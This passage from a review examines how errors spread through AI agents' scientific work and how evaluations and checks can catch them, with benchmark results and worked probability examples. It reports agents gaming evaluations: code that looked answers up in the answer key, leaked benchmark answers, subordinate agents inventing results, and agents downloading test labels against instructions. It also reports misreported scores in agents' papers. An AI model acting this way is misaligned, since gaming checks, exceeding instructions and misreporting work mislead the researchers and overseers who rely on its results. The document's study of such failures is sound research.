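| Type of criticism | Criticisms tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' comments were therefore useful as suggestions for what to test, even though the referees were poor at telling sound papers from flawed ones. The 49% is a share of criticisms, and several criticisms may concern the same paper, so it does not mean that half of the studies were wrong.

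While the referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. In the third, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.

The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. If the journal had accepted the paper, later agents could have used 91.7% as the score to beat.

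### Did agents reuse one another's wrong results?

Maier's account gives many figures on corrections and reviews, but none for how many wrong results other agents went on to use. Indirect evidence comes from citation chains in the community, which were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. Long sequences of studies building on one another were therefore probably uncommon, but twelve weeks is a short time for such chains to form.

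Errors could also spread without citations. Agents exchanged scripts and protocols, and a faulty script could put the same mistake into several studies that never cited each other. Many agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots, so two of them could make the same mistake without any contact.

Agents also tended to cite papers from their own group, according to *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha. If those papers used the same code or data, their agreement would add little support. Soha also notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, so some corrections credited to agents may have had human help.

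The project's archive of manuscripts, code, reviews and messages is public, so researchers could directly count the later studies that relied on an error. They could start with the conclusions that the guest editor's scripts overturned, find every study that cited them or reused the code behind them, and check whether that study's conclusion depended on the error. This would give a first estimate of *R*, though only for computational research by agents that knew others would review their work.

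### How long corrections took

A journal can retract a false paper soon after somebody exposes it, before other papers cite it. In 2015, a satirical paper described a man with his heart in his abdomen. A decade later, the journal *Medicine* published a case report of the same condition, apparently with images copied from the satirical paper. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* reports that the journal retracted the case report a week after an article raised the problem, and no other paper had cited it by then.

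| Error | Time until correction | Known spread by then |
|---|---|---|
| Second bixonimania preprint | 23 months after posting | One peer-reviewed article |
| *Cureus* article that cited it | 16 months after publication | No count |
| Case report based on the 2015 joke | One week after the article about it | No citations |
| Agents' own claims in the first laboratory | Often within hours of posting | No count |

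These times start from different points. The week for the case report is counted from its exposure, but the paper had been public for longer. The 23 months for bixonimania may not be typical, because the people who knew it was fake had planted it themselves. The agents' corrections appear fast partly because the figure leaves out errors that nobody caught.

The effect of a delay depends on how many rounds of repetition fit into it. If a correction stops all further repetition after *g* rounds, the expected total is

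(1 − *R*ᵍ⁺¹) / (1 − *R*)

The *Cureus* article appeared nearly seven months after the preprint it cited. At that pace, three rounds fit into 23 months, and with *R* at 0.9 the expected total is about 3.4 studies. If agents needed only a week per round, they could complete about 100 rounds in the same period, and the total would almost reach its limit of ten. To keep the total at 3.4, the correction would have to arrive in less than four weeks and reach every agent that might use the claim.

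## Evaluation designs that reveal how errors spread

A false marker gene costs a laboratory money only if four things happen in turn. The error has to arise, survive to the end of the agent's run, appear in the report without a warning, and persuade a reader to act on it. The probability of a wrong decision is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

*P*(wrong decision) = *P*(error arises) × *P*(it survives the run) × *P*(the report gives no warning) × *P*(the reader accepts it)

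The figures below are made up to show how the chain works.

| Step | Probability | Runs affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The error arises | 0.20 | 200 |
| It survives the run | 0.45 | 90 |
| The report gives no warning | 0.70 | 63 |
| The reader accepts it | 0.60 | 38 |

The product of the four probabilities is 3.8%. Halving any one of them halves the product to 1.9%, so cleaner data could help as much as more sceptical readers. This holds only if the other three stay the same. If a new automatic check halves the survival rate, but readers trust the checked reports more and accept 90% of the unflagged errors instead of 60%, the product falls only to 2.8%.

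Most benchmarks cover only one part of this chain. For example, SciConBench ends with the agent's paragraph, and Beck's experiment with emissions tables began with wrong values that the researchers had written themselves.

Multiplying figures from separate studies can give the wrong answer, because the errors that survive a run are not a random sample of those that arise. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are subtle. Of the obvious errors, 10% survive, and readers accept 25% of those they see. Of the subtle errors, 80% survive, and readers accept 95% of those they see. The average rates are 45% and 60%, as in the table. But eight out of nine surviving errors are subtle, so readers accept about 87% of the errors they see, and the probability of a wrong decision is 5.5% instead of 3.8%.

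### What each design measures

| Design | Held fixed | Measured | Part of the chain | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the final answer | The question and its right answer | Share of wrong answers | Arising and survival combined | Where the error began, and right answers reached by bad reasoning |
| Scoring stages separately | A prepared input for each stage | Mistakes at each stage | Arising | Whether later steps pass the mistake on |
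| Fault injection with clean controls | The planted error | How often it reaches the result, and false alarms on clean tasks | Survival | How often errors arise on their own |
| Replay from a corrected step | Everything before that step | Whether the outcome changes | Survival of one error | Failures that nobody has noticed |
| Claim-by-claim audit | The report and the trace | Claims the trace does not support | Missing warnings, and errors that arise in writing | Errors in the trace itself |
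| Blind trial with users | The report, apart from the error | How often people act on the error | Acceptance | How often agents write such reports |
| Seeding a false claim in the literature | The claim | Papers and answers that repeat it | Acceptance by later authors and agents | Repetitions that leave no public record |

Scoring only the final answer takes the least work, but it doesn't show how often errors arise or how often agents correct them. If 9% of answers are wrong, errors may have arisen in 20% of runs, with agents correcting just over half of them, or in 9% of runs, with agents correcting none. Improving error correction would be the obvious priority only in the second case.

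A right answer can also rest on a wrong explanation, as in Eulig's photon experiments. His position paper, *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, proposes a simple addition to any benchmark that uses simulations. Evaluators put the agent in a setting where a standard measure is known to fail and score whether the agent notices the failure without a hint.

Stage scores show where agents make mistakes, but not which of those mistakes affect the final result. For instance, Huang and colleagues score the levels of DISCERN separately, so an agent's bad data never reaches its own analysis. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in the reports of three "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write cited reports, back to the agent that caused them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that coordinates the others had one of the lowest error rates, 30.9%, but caused 84.7% of the errors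 in the final reports. In another system, MS-Agent, the coordinator had an error rate of only 16.8% but caused 52.6% of the final errors. Improving only the agent with the worst stage score could therefore have left most of the errors in the final reports.

### Planting errors

If an error arises in 2% of runs, a researcher needs about 1,000 runs to collect 20 examples of it. Planting the error in every run gives 1,000 examples, and the result no longer depends on how often the agent would have made the mistake. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) gives this reason for planting errors in which an agent works on the wrong record. Capable models seldom made the mistake unaided, so the researchers put a wrong identifier into the workflow's saved state and added a message to the history that made it look as if the agent had chosen that identifier.

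The type of fault affects what a test can show. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) runs each task once without a fault and once with each applicable fault type, from a set of nine. Some faults, such as a timeout, have a 0.5 probability of clearing when the agent retries. Others, such as a missing file, are permanent, and the agent has to find another route or report that it can't get the data. Every task has a planned alternative route, so the agent never has to invent a result. However, most of the faults produce an error message, so the test reveals little about silent errors.

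*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same planted error and the same wrong result may still differ in whether the agent dismissed contradicting evidence. Suppose two agents inherit a wrong sample size. One later opens the original data, which contain the right number, and ignores it, while the other never comes across the right number. A test that records only the outcome would treat the two alike. Evaluators therefore need to record whether the agent saw contradicting evidence, and whether it saw it before or after using the wrong value.

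Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, as the results on Who&When Pro suggest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the difference could be larger for human reviewers. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain may be ones that people tend to overlook. The paper does not measure this difference, but its argument suggests treating a detection rate for planted errors as an upper estimate. Planting mistakes that agents have made in real runs, such as the wrong denominator in the weather forecast comparison, would make the test more realistic.

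Planting errors can help estimate how many natural errors nobody catches. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes experiments whose logs show who introduced each recorded error and who caught it. One experiment had 162 corrections, 102 of them on operational matters and 21 on scientific ones. The log can't include errors that went unnoticed, so it doesn't show whether scientific errors were rare or just hard to see.

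Suppose such a team also planted 20 errors and caught 12 of them and 30 natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, those 30 are about 60% of all the natural errors, and about 20 remain. If natural errors are harder to catch, more than 20 remain.

### Why clean controls are needed

Take 100 analyses, of which 20 contain a serious fault, and three ways of checking them.

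| Checker | Faults caught, of 20 | Sound analyses flagged, of 80 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | no warnings |
| Uses judgment | 16 | 8 | 67% |

On a benchmark made up only of faulty analyses, a checker that flags everything would score 100%, while a more selective checker that flags 80% of faulty analyses and 10% of sound ones would score 80%. Yet the first checker is useless, because its warnings don't distinguish bad analyses from good ones. Subtracting the false-alarm rate, measured on sound analyses, from the detection rate corrects the ranking. The selective checker then scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and a checker that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

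In DISCERN, eight models often rejected clean data, accepting it in only 19 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra had the highest data-handling score but accepted only one of the eight clean datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five and scored slightly lower. False alarms had little effect on the total score because only eight of the 79 data-handling tasks used clean data.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses matched controls to test decisions in the middle of a run. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, where each analysis is valid only if some condition holds. For example, before an agent investigates why a product varies, it has to test the measuring device. If the device accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the study, the agent should stop or change course.

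The tasks include two matched versions of each of 40 decision points. The agent is at the same place in the same workflow in both, but the data differ, so continuing is right in one version ("go") and wrong in the other ("no-go"). Across 13 models, agents made the right decision 92% of the time on the go versions and 19% of the time on the no-go versions. No model got both versions right at more than seven of the 40 points.

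Failing to run the check explains only part of this. In 272 no-go decisions, the agent reported a check result that the scoring program confirmed as correct. It still went on to the wrong analysis in 201 of them.

The matched versions also show a drawback of one possible remedy. When the instructions said that a justified stop would count as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's share of correct no-go decisions rose from 23% to 79%, but its share of correct go decisions fell from 82% to 67%. A test with only no-go tasks would have missed that decline. The benchmark has 52 no-go decisions and 248 go decisions, so Astra got about 29 more no-go decisions right and about 37 more go decisions wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more harm a wrong analysis does than an unnecessary stop.

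### From the run to the report

DMAIC-Bench also checks whether some errors reach the agent's report. Quality-control experts read a sample of reports without knowing which agent had written them. In 32 of the sampled cases, the agent had run a calculation when the correct decision was not to run it. Seventeen of those reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action, while the other 15 withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. Counting every forbidden calculation as a failure would therefore overstate how much bad evidence reaches readers.

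After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Peng and colleagues estimate that reports act on invalid evidence in 47% of no-go decisions (interval 31% to 61%). The rate probably varies a lot by field and instructions. On a separate set of genetics tasks, three models each took the right route in 17 to 23 of 24 no-go decisions.

An audit can test whether anyone could find such errors from the records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) took 50 claims from each of three research systems that had built programs to classify variable stars. It altered 25 of each 50 to make the results look better, then had an auditing agent look for the altered claims. With the full trace from the paper's own system, also called DiscoveryAgent, the best auditor had an F1 of 0.965. With the report alone, its F1 was 0.268. That is much worse than the F1 of 0.67 it would have had by marking all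 50 claims as false, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

A missing warning was especially hard to find. The researchers altered one report from a general coding agent by deleting its warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion, even with the trace, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

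Queen and colleagues then planted errors in a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's runs and gave eight people an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved research records and an audit agent they could question.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
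| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but with four people per group it is only a rough estimate. The audit group also reported 19 findings that matched no planted error. These could be genuine mistakes in the original paper or false alarms, and the study did not give other reviewers an unaltered copy, which would have helped to tell which. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, and someone who reads a paper to plan an experiment may be less suspicious.

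### Trials with people who have to act

To measure acceptance, researchers have to give people a report and a decision that depends on it. A small trial in *Insights Generator* (2026) could serve as a template. Twelve participants each received one of two AI-written reports about an agent's failures, without knowing which system had produced it, and used it to modify the agent. The researchers fixed the agent's language model and three other settings, so participants couldn't improve the agent just by switching to a better model. The trial compared how useful the two kinds of report were. To measure harm, researchers could give half of the participants a report and the other half a corrupted version of it.

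*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes a larger trial in which people reported illegal online content. The trial randomly assigned different AI errors to the 300 participants who had AI help, and each of them also did one task in which the AI was right. Without this error-free task, a participant who rejected all AI advice would seem very good at spotting errors.

A trial can also isolate a single cause. In an experiment that Roy and colleagues cite, clinicians received the same wrong advice, but some thought it came from an AI and others thought it came from a human expert. Accuracy did not differ between the two groups.

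Researchers can test whether later authors and chatbots accept a false claim by planting it in the literature, as they did with the bixonimania preprints. But nobody knows how many people or programs read those preprints and rejected the claim, and the researchers couldn't fully withdraw it once others had repeated it. An archive used only by agents would avoid both problems, because its software could log each time an agent opened the paper, and the researchers could delete everything afterwards.

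### Judges who know the answer

Evaluators have nothing to compare an agent's conclusion with if nobody has answered the research question, and the agent can look up the answer if it is public. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper judged the agent's work.

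In the six-day experiment mentioned earlier, agents worked on two research questions and gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped to set the computing budgets. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for calls to the model and full access to the web. The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a conference scale from 1 to 6, and both scores mean rejection. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

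Reviewers who had spent months on a question could see when a conclusion went too far. In the project on detecting changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success, then concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own reviewing program had already returned a correct objection, that negative results from six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out an advantage, but the error remained.

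In five other cases, Kirgis and colleagues found that a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result. The supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught all five before the final draft. The researchers also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive.

*Into the Unknown* seems to conflict with this result because it reports many integrity failures, but its count includes honest slips, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation in favour of a result. The models, instructions and research questions also differed, and two papers are too few to show which result is more typical.

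The experiment also shows why clean controls matter. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The human experts also rejected the papers, which is consistent with the program being reliable or with it rejecting everything. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which is true. They could have tested this by having the program also review the human authors' own papers.

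Shadow evaluations have other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up weak negative results. The method also needs days of an expert's time for each paper and a steady supply of unpublished work. The human paper on personas is now public, so an agent with web access could look up its findings.

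### How far to trust the graders

Blind peer review is an unreliable measure, although it would remove reviewers' bias against AI. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and report only those accepted. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

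A rubric makes grading more consistent by replacing a general judgment with specific questions, but it doesn't cover faults that nobody anticipated. For *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 drafted the task instructions and rubrics from the scientists' answers about what a good paper would need, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

Experts may also agree that an analysis is sound when its conclusion is wrong. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) examines 160 analyses in which agents gave opposing answers to the same research questions. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics each reviewed a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 78%. The average reviewer passed 69%, so the result depends partly on how the researchers combine the votes. Analyses on both sides of each question passed. Opposite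 answers can't both be right, so a check for methodological errors can miss wrong conclusions.

Model judges are cheaper than experts, but their verdicts vary. In DMAIC-Bench, three model judges agreed only moderately with the experts and disagreed with one another about how often agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports, so Peng and colleagues used the experts' figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge regrade some of the papers from *Into the Unknown* and knew of no earlier study that had tested integrity verdicts this way.

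A model judge may also miss more errors from some agents than from others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that model judges' errors on software fixes depended on which agent had written the fix, even when the judges saw only the code. Suppose two agents each get 30% of their results wrong, and a judge misses 10% of one agent's errors and 40% of the other's. If the judge raises no false alarms, the measured error rates are 27% and 18%, and the second agent appears much more accurate. To detect this, experts would have to check a sample of results from every agent, including new versions.

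If an agent finds a benchmark's answers online, its measured error rate will be too low even if the grading is perfect. An agent that would get 40% of questions wrong but looks up a quarter of the answers has a measured error rate of 30%. Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos from a comparison on predicting the effects of protein mutations because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. In an earlier run, DiscoveryAgent had also downloaded test data, against its instructions. An audit agent identified the round when this happened, and the researchers went back to the last clean checkpoint, blocked the known sources and reran the later rounds.

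### A test of the whole chain

A full test would plant an error at the start of a run and follow it to a decision with real consequences. The contaminated RNA example could work like this:

1. Researchers choose a single-cell dataset for which they already know, from unpublished experiments, which genes drive the cells' behaviour. They make a second version with added ambient RNA that turns Gene S into a false marker.
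2. Agents analyse both versions many times. The researchers record whether Gene S reaches the final result and whether the report warns about contamination.
3. Biologists who have agreed to take part in a study of research tools each receive one unedited report at random, along with its code and trace. They don't know which version of the data it came from.
4. Each biologist gets a budget for one experiment and chooses a gene to silence. Choosing Gene S counts as the wrong decision.
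5. The laboratory does the experiment, and the researchers record whether the biologist discovers the error and how long it takes.
6. The researchers reveal the planted error before anyone publishes or builds on the result.

The clean version shows how often biologists would choose Gene S without the planted error. The difference between the two groups' rates is the effect of the error, and the records from steps 2 to 4 show where the error stopped when it didn't affect the choice. To estimate how often contamination leads biologists to choose a false marker in practice, the researchers would multiply that effect by the share of ordinary datasets with enough contamination to create one.

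Planting the error also reduces the number of biologists the test needs. With the probabilities from the start of this section, a planted error leads to a wrong decision in 0.45 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 18.9% of cases. If 5% of biologists would choose Gene S anyway, about 24% would choose it with the planted error and 5% without it. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 50 biologists per group. If the researchers instead waited for the error to arise on its own in 20% of runs, the rates would be about 9% and 5%, and they would need about 700 per group.

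A search of 2026 preprints found no study that followed a planted error from an agent's run to a real decision, though medical journals or company reports may contain one. Several studies cover part of that path. Peng and colleagues followed errors from the run to the report, and Queen and colleagues tested whether readers could find errors in a finished paper. The trial with physicians and ChatGPT followed errors from flawed advice to a diagnosis, but the cases were written exercises. The researchers also put the errors directly into the advice, so no agent could have caught them first.

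## Checks that stop an error before it is used

A check can catch an error only if it examines something that the error has changed. A test for stray RNA might catch Gene S, the false marker in the contaminated RNA example, but confirming that the file is intact would not, because the file with the wrong result is intact. A check that catches an error protects the laboratory only if failing the check keeps the result out of use. Every check also has a downside, such as using computing time, taking a person's attention, or holding back correct results by mistake.

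| Check | What it examines | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release control | Files and test results during the run | Use of an invalid output | Extra tests, and valid outputs withheld |
| Audit agent | The report and the trace | A claim that the trace contradicts | False alarms that a person has to resolve |
| Evidence chain | The link from each claim to a source, log or program | A claim with no support | Record-keeping throughout the run |
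| Critique by models | The claim and the case for it | A weak or false claim | True claims rejected or left undecided |
| Voting | Several models' answers | A mistake that most of the models don't share | Several runs instead of one |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer has time to read | A risky decision | Expert time |

### Release control

Acharya and colleagues added a controller that decides which of a workflow's outputs may be used. It can run extra tests called validators, have a step redone, or withhold an output. They tried it on the epidemic workflow and on one that averages and ranks results from a published comparison of genetic analysis software.

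The researchers tested every release policy on the same 60 cases, 30 per workflow. Each case required two outputs, for a total of 120. Twenty cases had no harmful fault. In the other 40, the researchers planted a silent error in one branch, an outdated input, a fault in a step that both branches share, or a late correction. The faults affected 55 of the 120 outputs.

| Policy | Valid outputs delivered | Invalid outputs released | Validators added | Average cost per case |
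|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at the first failed check | 48 | 0 | none (all checks built in) | 13.0 |
| Stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | none (all checks built in) | 15.5 |
| Fixed rules, with repairs | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Validate every candidate result | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.2 |
| Validate according to estimated risk | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.7 |
| Validate at random, about as often | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.8 |

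The fixed rules added a validator only if a mandatory check found an error at least half the permitted maximum. No check did, so the rules never added one and released 37 invalid outputs, including all 20 affected by a fault in a shared step. This was a weak baseline, because a more sensitive rule might have done better.

Validating every candidate let no invalid outputs through, but cost more than twice as much as the fixed rules. The risk-based policy also let none through and used 31% fewer validators, but it delivered 12 fewer valid outputs. It used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a result was invalid from its check results and the history of the files behind it. Without that history, the model was safe mainly because it withheld so many outputs. In the workflow with the published table, it delivered only two of 60 valid outputs and withheld all 20 from the cases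 with no harmful fault.

The experiment doesn't show that placing validators by estimated risk works better than placing them at random. Random placement released three invalid outputs and risk-based placement released none, but 60 cases are too few to reliably distinguish the two. Both delivered about the same number of valid outputs.

Three open-weight language models chose repairs from a fixed menu and reviewed results before release, but none improved on the same policy without a model. Under the risk-based policy, adding Gemma 3 27B reduced the number of valid outputs from 100 to 84. The models approved all 846 candidates they reviewed, including 132 invalid ones (44 for each model). But they had been instructed to approve any candidate that had passed its required checks, and the controller showed them only those candidates. Their approvals are therefore weak evidence of how well a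 model would find mistakes if asked to look for them.

The study covers only two workflows, and all of its faults are synthetic. The same team designed the faults and the validators. The validators raised no false alarms during development, but checks on real research probably would. The researchers also added the policy of validating everything after they saw the first results.

### When to release, test or withhold

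The risk-based policy follows the same rule as in the earlier discussion of high-stakes uses. If λI is the cost of releasing an invalid output and λW the cost of leaving the user without a valid one, it releases an output only when the probability *p* that the output is invalid satisfies

*p* < *p*\* = λW / (λI + λW)

With costs of 9 and 1, the threshold *p*\* is 1 / (9 + 1), or 0.1.

The controller can also test an output before deciding. Suppose a validator costs 0.2, catches 90% of invalid outputs and never flags a valid one. An invalid output then slips through with probability 0.1*p*, at a cost of 10 (9 for the harm and 1 for the unmet need), and the validator stops one with probability 0.9*p*, at a cost of 1. The expected loss is

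0.2 + 10 × 0.1*p* + 1 × 0.9*p* = 0.2 + 1.9*p*

The loss from testing is less than the loss from immediate release (10*p*) if *p* is above about 2.5%, and less than the loss from withholding (1) if *p* is below about 42%. An output with a 20% chance of being wrong is therefore worth testing before release. Testing isn't worthwhile when the chance is 1%, so good risk estimates can save validators unnecessary work.

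The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*. In the experiment, the risk model was trained and tested on the same kinds of planted faults, but a laboratory would have to estimate *p* for faults it may never have seen.

### Audit agents and the quality of the record

Release control works best when someone can write the tests in advance. An audit agent can check more open-ended work by comparing the claims in a report with the trace. Queen and colleagues tested auditors on altered claims about variable stars. The best auditor reached an F1 of 0.965 on the records of their own system, DiscoveryAgent, which is roughly the score for catching 24 of the 25 altered claims and raising one false alarm.

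The auditors did worse on the records of two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent, than on DiscoveryAgent's. The best auditor ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors running on two other GPT-5.6 models came close to it on DiscoveryAgent's records, but their accuracy fell more on the other systems' records.

In the missed errors that the paper describes, the evidence was in the trace but hard to find. One altered Kosmos claim gave the share of data available in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Three of six audits missed this because the dataset summary pointed to another file that held the true value. Another claim gave the rate at which the classifier confused two rare types of star as 34% instead of 43%. Four of nine audits missed it because the right number was in a notebook's output, not in the main results table. In the coding agent's records, several summaries mixed scores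 from different versions of the classifier, and two of nine audits missed scores that the researchers had inflated.

DiscoveryAgent saves each research query with its report and, where relevant, a copy of the code at that point, so an auditor can trace a claim to the step that produced it. Kosmos provided 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files, and the coding agent left a single working folder. The three systems also made different claims, but DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after Queen and colleagues adjusted for the type and difficulty of the alterations.

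Like the provenance checker, an auditor that only compares a report with its trace can't find errors in the trace itself, such as an analysis of contaminated RNA data that the agent reported faithfully.

Poor records also limit what a person can establish. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies "claim drift", in which a claim no longer matches its source, code or experiment. For example, an agent may plan to add a component to an existing model but build a replacement instead, then credit the improvement to the planned addition. The paper's system, XCIENTIST, writes a contract for each stage that lists what the agent must build, compare and save. Separate validators inspect the outputs before the next stage begins.

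They audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems on three computing tasks. For each claim, they checked the relevant links to its sources, its code and its experiments. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

| System | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (1%) | 56 (50%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5%) | 65 (59%) |
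| The AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (6%) | 51 (42%) |

XCIENTIST's advantage is mostly that people could verify its claims. EvoScientist had about the same rate of confirmed mismatches, but people could not check half of its links, so nobody knows how many of those were wrong.

### Requiring evidence for every claim

An agent can also build the record while it works, to keep unsupported claims out of the report. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that must trace every claim to evidence.

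1. It retrieves papers from a scholarly database, reads up to 100 of them in full, and records where each came from.
2. It develops and tests solutions, and saves the scores and logs.
3. It drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to a log line, a score, a reference or a test result. A program confirms that the tagged items exist and that the main score matches.
4. It writes the paper, checks each claim against its evidence again, and rewrites or deletes the claims that fail.

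The researchers then audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems, on problems such as moving data cheaply between cloud providers. They reran the submitted programs to check the reported scores, looked up every reference, and had language models compare the described methods with the code.

| System | Scores reproduced | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
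| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

The AI Scientist-v2 also had no invented references, because it takes them from search results instead of the model's memory, so a full evidence chain is evidently not necessary to prevent them. It did much worse at reporting scores. In four of its seven failures, the paper reported a score from a different experiment than the one that produced the submitted program. One paper gave 25.39 for a program that had scored 22.79. The low figure for how well its papers' methods matched their code is less informative, because its software was a poor fit for these tasks.

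ScientistOne's verifier missed one serious mismatch. A paper described a search guided by a language model, but the submitted program followed a fixed routing procedure and never called a language model. The team that ran the audit had built ScientistOne to meet the audit's standard, so an independent audit might be less favourable.

In a separate check, 627 of 639 numbers in ScientistOne's papers matched the log line in their tag to within 5%. This check only compares values. The provenance checker described earlier tries to establish whether the logged value measures what the sentence says it does.

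### Traceable claims can still be wrong

In a paper by DeepScientist, a real number supported a false conclusion. The task was to minimise a cost, but the paper stated that higher values were better, so the baseline's 1035.1 looked like the best result when it was the worst. Tracing that number to its source would only have confirmed that it was real.

ScientistOne's papers have weaknesses of this kind too. An automated reviewer gave them an average soundness score of 2.3 out of 4 and recommended accepting six of the 15. That was the best result of the five systems, but the reviewer often criticised the papers for omitting comparisons with published methods and for testing proxies instead of complete systems. It also criticised vague claims such as "near-optimal", which are hard to check against a log.

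In the contaminated RNA example, an evidence chain would lead from the claim about Gene S to a table of marker genes, and from there to the counted molecules. Every link would be intact, but someone would still have to ask whether the molecules came from the right cells.

### Tying beliefs to tests

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) applies the same idea to the reasoning that leads to a conclusion. Under its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, an agent registers each hypothesis and its own estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change the estimate only by attaching evidence. If the evidence comes from a computation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the method and the result are trustworthy. The software marks a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. The agent can't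 delete anything from the log, so a person can later see which evidence changed each estimate.

The protocol was tested on questions about why a simulation model favours certain crystal structures. In one run, the agent proposed 16 hypotheses and eventually marked each as supported, refuted or dormant. In another, it assigned a probability of 0.50 to a plausible explanation based on the atoms' electrons, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing.

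An agent with the same language model and computing tools, but with a planner instead of the protocol, spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Part of that difference comes from the study's design, since the protocol provides a tool for updating beliefs and the researchers counted its use. The researchers ran each agent only three times and did not measure whether the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

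The probabilities are the agent's own judgments. In one example, evidence lowered a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16. By Bayes' rule, that change is justified if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely to occur with the hypothesis false as with it true:

(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.16 / 0.84) ≈ 2.8

Nothing in the protocol checks that factor, so an agent could certify a poor simulation and raise its belief in an idea it favours. In the main tests, the agent never overturned a hypothesis in which its starting belief was above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have tested those hypotheses too gently, and suggest having an independent auditor review the evidence.

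Weaker models also used the protocol less fully. In one of three runs with GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached any results. The protocol makes ignored evidence easy to find, but it does not force an agent to use it.

### Critics that answer "uncertain"

An independent auditor would often be another language model. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tests pipelines in which several agents propose, criticise and try to refute scientific claims. It covers five models and three kinds of task: checking biomedical claims, interpreting synthetic statistical experiments and judging whether an idea is new.

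The pipelines were supposed to lower the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o avoided mistakes largely by answering "uncertain", so they missed many true claims. In many conditions, the false discovery rate was undefined.

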